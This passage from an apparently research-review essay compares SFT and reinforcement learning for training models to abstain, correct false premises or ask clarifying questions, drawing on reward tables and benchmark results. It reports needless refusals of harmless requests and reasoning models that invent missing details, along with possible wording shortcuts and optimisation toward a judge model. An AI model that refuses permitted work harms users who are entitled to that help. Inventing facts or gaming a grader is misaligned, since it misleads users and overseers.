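Luo and colleagues retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters after changing a selected 2.5% of the SFT data. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing only their replies with abstentions raised abstention recall much more, and replacing the replies with direct answers lowered it. Rewriting the same number of random examples had smaller effects in both directions.

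Such a large change after so few rewritten examples could mean that the model already had the ability, but it could also mean that the model quickly learned a rule based on wording. The pattern of gains suggests that fine-tuning did not bring out a general readiness to abstain whenever evidence is missing. Recall rose most on questions with unknown answers and false premises, the two types used to select the examples. It rose much less on questions with missing context, the type a robot faces when asked about a bathroom it hasn't seen.

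Luo and colleagues' main experiments do not rule out wording cues, since questions with unknown answers often share phrases such as "How long will it be before". They report no substantial loss of precision from the rewriting. But when they used the same method to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, one version cut the score on a test of harmless requests from 0.516 to 0.252.

### When guessing pays

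SFT trains a model to reproduce example replies, and its loss has no separate penalties for an unfounded answer and a needless refusal. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores replies the model writes itself and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so researchers can choose how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake.

Many reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers. The table compares a simple reward of this kind with the one in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026). The table leaves out Abstain-R1's separate reward for correct formatting, which is worth 1 point, as much as a correct answer.

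| Reply | Reward for correct answers only | Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an answerable question | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 0 | 0 |
| Any answer to an unanswerable question | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" to an answerable question | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, with the right explanation | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, with a wrong explanation | 0 | 0.3 |

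Under the first scheme, abstaining never earns anything, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

Under the second, it depends on how likely the question is to be unanswerable. Let $u$ be that probability, $a$ the chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and $c$ the chance of giving the right explanation if it isn't. Formatting aside, abstaining has the higher expected reward when

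$$u(0.3 + 0.7c) - (1-u) > (1-u)a$$

If $a$ is 60% and $c$ is 80%, the model should abstain once $u$ exceeds 65%, or 41% without the penalty for needless refusals.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason abstain less. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were fine-tuned from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions.

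That comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because it treats all the reasoning fine-tuning as one step. Tülu 3 provides better evidence, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention recall rose for most types of question during SFT and a second stage based on preferences between replies. It then fell after RL that rewarded verifiably correct maths answers and instruction-following, as expected from the payoff table.

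The results don't show that the models became worse at recognising unanswerable questions. The drop is mainly in recall, and reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL's recall on AbstainEQA with almost no change in d′. F1 showed the same trend on AbstentionBench, but F1 also falls when a model just abstains less often. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer, so at least some recognition remained.

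Wording cues are less of a concern here, because they would make abstaining easier. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question of a maths problem. The reasoning models often invented the missing details instead of abstaining.

SFT did not always help Tülu 3 either. Its recall on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. If they are right, the data caused the drop, rather than SFT as a method.

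### Does reinforcement learning do better than SFT?

*Abstain-R1* provides a more direct comparison. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text model, on 4,600 worked examples. They then trained it with RL on mathematical questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

The RL method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several replies, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. For example, formatting aside, one reply to an unanswerable question might earn 1, an abstention with the wrong explanation 0.3, and two guesses 0 each. The average is 0.325, so training makes the first reply more likely, the guesses less likely, and the abstention with the wrong explanation slightly less likely. If all the replies are guesses, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The model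 therefore has to abstain sometimes before RL can reinforce abstention, which is one reason to begin with SFT.

Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions from mixed subjects. The d′ values are calculated from their refusal rates.

| Version of the 3B model | Correct refusals | Needless refusals | d′ | Unanswerable questions correctly explained | Answerable questions answered correctly |
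|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.4 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 1.0 | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 1.0 | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| RL only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then RL (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.3 | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| SFT, extended to the RL questions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 1.5 | 63.6% | 47.1% |

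The second row is the best evidence here for the elicitation hypothesis. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about as well as it did after SFT on 4,600 examples. It is unlikely to have learned the benchmark's telltale words from one unanswerable example. More likely, it could already make the distinction and the example showed it how to respond, although the distinction could still rest partly on familiar kinds of wording.

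RL improved on the first round of SFT, but the extended SFT run separated answerable from unanswerable questions at least as well as the RL model, Abstain-R1. That run used the RL questions, with reasoning written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. It was less accurate on the answerable questions it attempted, getting about 62% right compared with 72% for Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that RL gives the best overall balance. Their figures support that, but they don't show that SFT is inherently worse at teaching a model when to abstain.

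Changing the penalty for needless refusals affected caution more than recognition. Without the penalty, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions and 36.2% of the answerable ones. With the full penalty, it refused 68.1% and 20.4%, respectively. d′ was 1.3 in both cases.

None of the main tests excludes wording cues. The reward depends only on the reply, so a rule based on wording earns full reward whenever it produces the right one. On DECLINECRAFT, which has much weaker wording cues, most of Abstain-R1's gain over its base model came from the prompt template. RL can also reduce abstention if the rewards favour answering, as happened to the small model in *When Silence Is Golden*.

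### Adding images

In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) trained two small VLMs with SFT followed by GRPO. Their benchmark, KoNA, tests whether a model can answer one part of a request and decline or correct another. For example, a user might ask what large object lies in front of the four elephants. If the picture shows a different number of elephants, the model should correct the number and still name the object.

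The five categories are false premises, details that the image doesn't reveal, facts that no image could confirm, tasks the model can't perform and unsafe requests. Declining unsafe requests goes beyond abstaining for lack of evidence. SFT used 1,200 examples, and GRPO used another 100. A reply scored 1 if it handled the problematic part correctly, or 0.7 if it did so but got a fact wrong in the answerable part. It scored 0 if it mishandled the problematic part.

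On requests that mix both parts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 11% to 87% and InternVL3-2B's from 10% to 90%. Kim and colleagues also measured how often each model properly answered requests with no problematic part.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 73% |
| SFT without fully answerable requests | 38% | 53% |
| SFT with fully answerable requests | 60% | 64% |
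| SFT with fully answerable requests, then GRPO | 70% | 71% |

SFT on problematic requests alone seriously hurt performance. Including fully answerable requests, which made up only 100 of the 1,200 SFT examples, recovered 22 points for InternVL and 11 for Qwen. GRPO recovered another 10 points for InternVL and 7 for Qwen. Much of the harm therefore came from leaving answerable requests out of the training data rather than from SFT itself.

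GPT-5-mini scored the replies during both GRPO and testing, so the models might have learned to write replies that GPT-5-mini in particular scores highly. This probably doesn't explain much of the gain, since GPT-5-mini agreed with human judgments on 94.8% of a sample of 640 outputs.

The wording of the requests is a larger problem, because Kim and colleagues made the answerable versions by changing the request and keeping the image. A text-only model could learn to refuse a request to perform a shave and answer a request to describe the razor. Both trained models scored at least 99% on simple requests for impossible tasks or unsafe help, where the problem is usually clear from the text.

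Requests with false premises give better evidence that the models use the image, because the right correction often depends on what the image shows. On mixed requests with false premises, Qwen's accuracy rose from 9% to 72%, and InternVL's from 10% to 82%. However, the main experiments have no image-free baseline, so they don't show how much of this gain could come from the wording of the requests alone.

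Kim and colleagues also extended four other benchmarks with mixed requests. The trained models scored between 53% and 62% on these, well above the untrained models' 6% to 28% but far below the trained models' own scores on KoNA.

### An agent that learns to ask

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison in the setting closest to a household robot's. A simulated robot receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to explore, ask yes/no questions about colour, place or size, and deliver the cup the user had in mind.

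Both versions of the agent started from the same model, with 0.5 billion parameters. One learned by SFT from about 40,000 successful runs by a scripted expert, which explored the home and then used a language model to choose its questions. The other learned by RL over 50 million steps. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = r_1 \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} + r_2 \mathbb{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + r_3 \mathbb{1}_{\text{useful question}} - r_4 \mathbb{1}_{\text{over budget}} - r_5$$

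Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the event occurs at that step and 0 otherwise. The last term is a small penalty for every step. A language model with access to the simulator's hidden data identified in advance which subgoals and questions would help.

The harder test in the table requires more questions per task than training did. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum needed.

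| Agent | Success in new scenes | Question ratio | Success on harder tasks in new scenes | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| RL, reward for success only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| RL, no reward for useful questions | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| RL, full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

RL with the full reward was more successful than SFT by 42 and 31 points, although the abstract gives its lead over the baselines as 19 to 40 points. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that the SFT agent asked too few questions. Without the reward for useful questions, RL did worse than SFT.

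The RL agent finished many more tasks than the SFT agent but asked many unnecessary questions, even though the default reward penalised every question beyond the minimum. Ramrakhya and colleagues also report an efficiency score, which gives a successful run 1 point if the agent asked exactly the questions it needed, with a deduction for each missing, surplus or irrelevant one. In new scenes, dividing that score by the success rate gives an average of 0.97 per successful run for SFT and 0.70 for RL.

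The RL agent could not reach its success rate through wording alone, because it has to find the cups and choose questions that tell them apart. But every task in the test requires at least one question, so an agent that always asks is never wrong about whether to ask. The test can't show whether the agent would ask "Do you want the red cup?" in a home with only one cup. The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because the RL agent practised on its own mistakes for millions of steps, while the SFT agent saw only an expert's successes. Part of the gap may therefore come from exploring and handling objects rather than from recognising ambiguity.

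A fairer test would train the same agent with SFT and with RL on the same tasks, giving each instruction equally often in homes with one cup and in homes with several. This pairing would also change what either method teaches. Suppose that a correct decision to ask or act earns 1 point, and that wording predicts the right decision 95% of the time, as it might in an unpaired dataset. An agent that also looks at the scene can then gain at most 0.05 points per task on average. With pairing, an agent that relies on wording alone averages only 0.5 points, and looking at the scene can gain it another 0.5. Pairing also pushes SFT towards using the scene, because the wording no longer helps predict the target. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* trained on similar questions with the object in view and with it hidden, and SFT alone improved both abstentions and answers.
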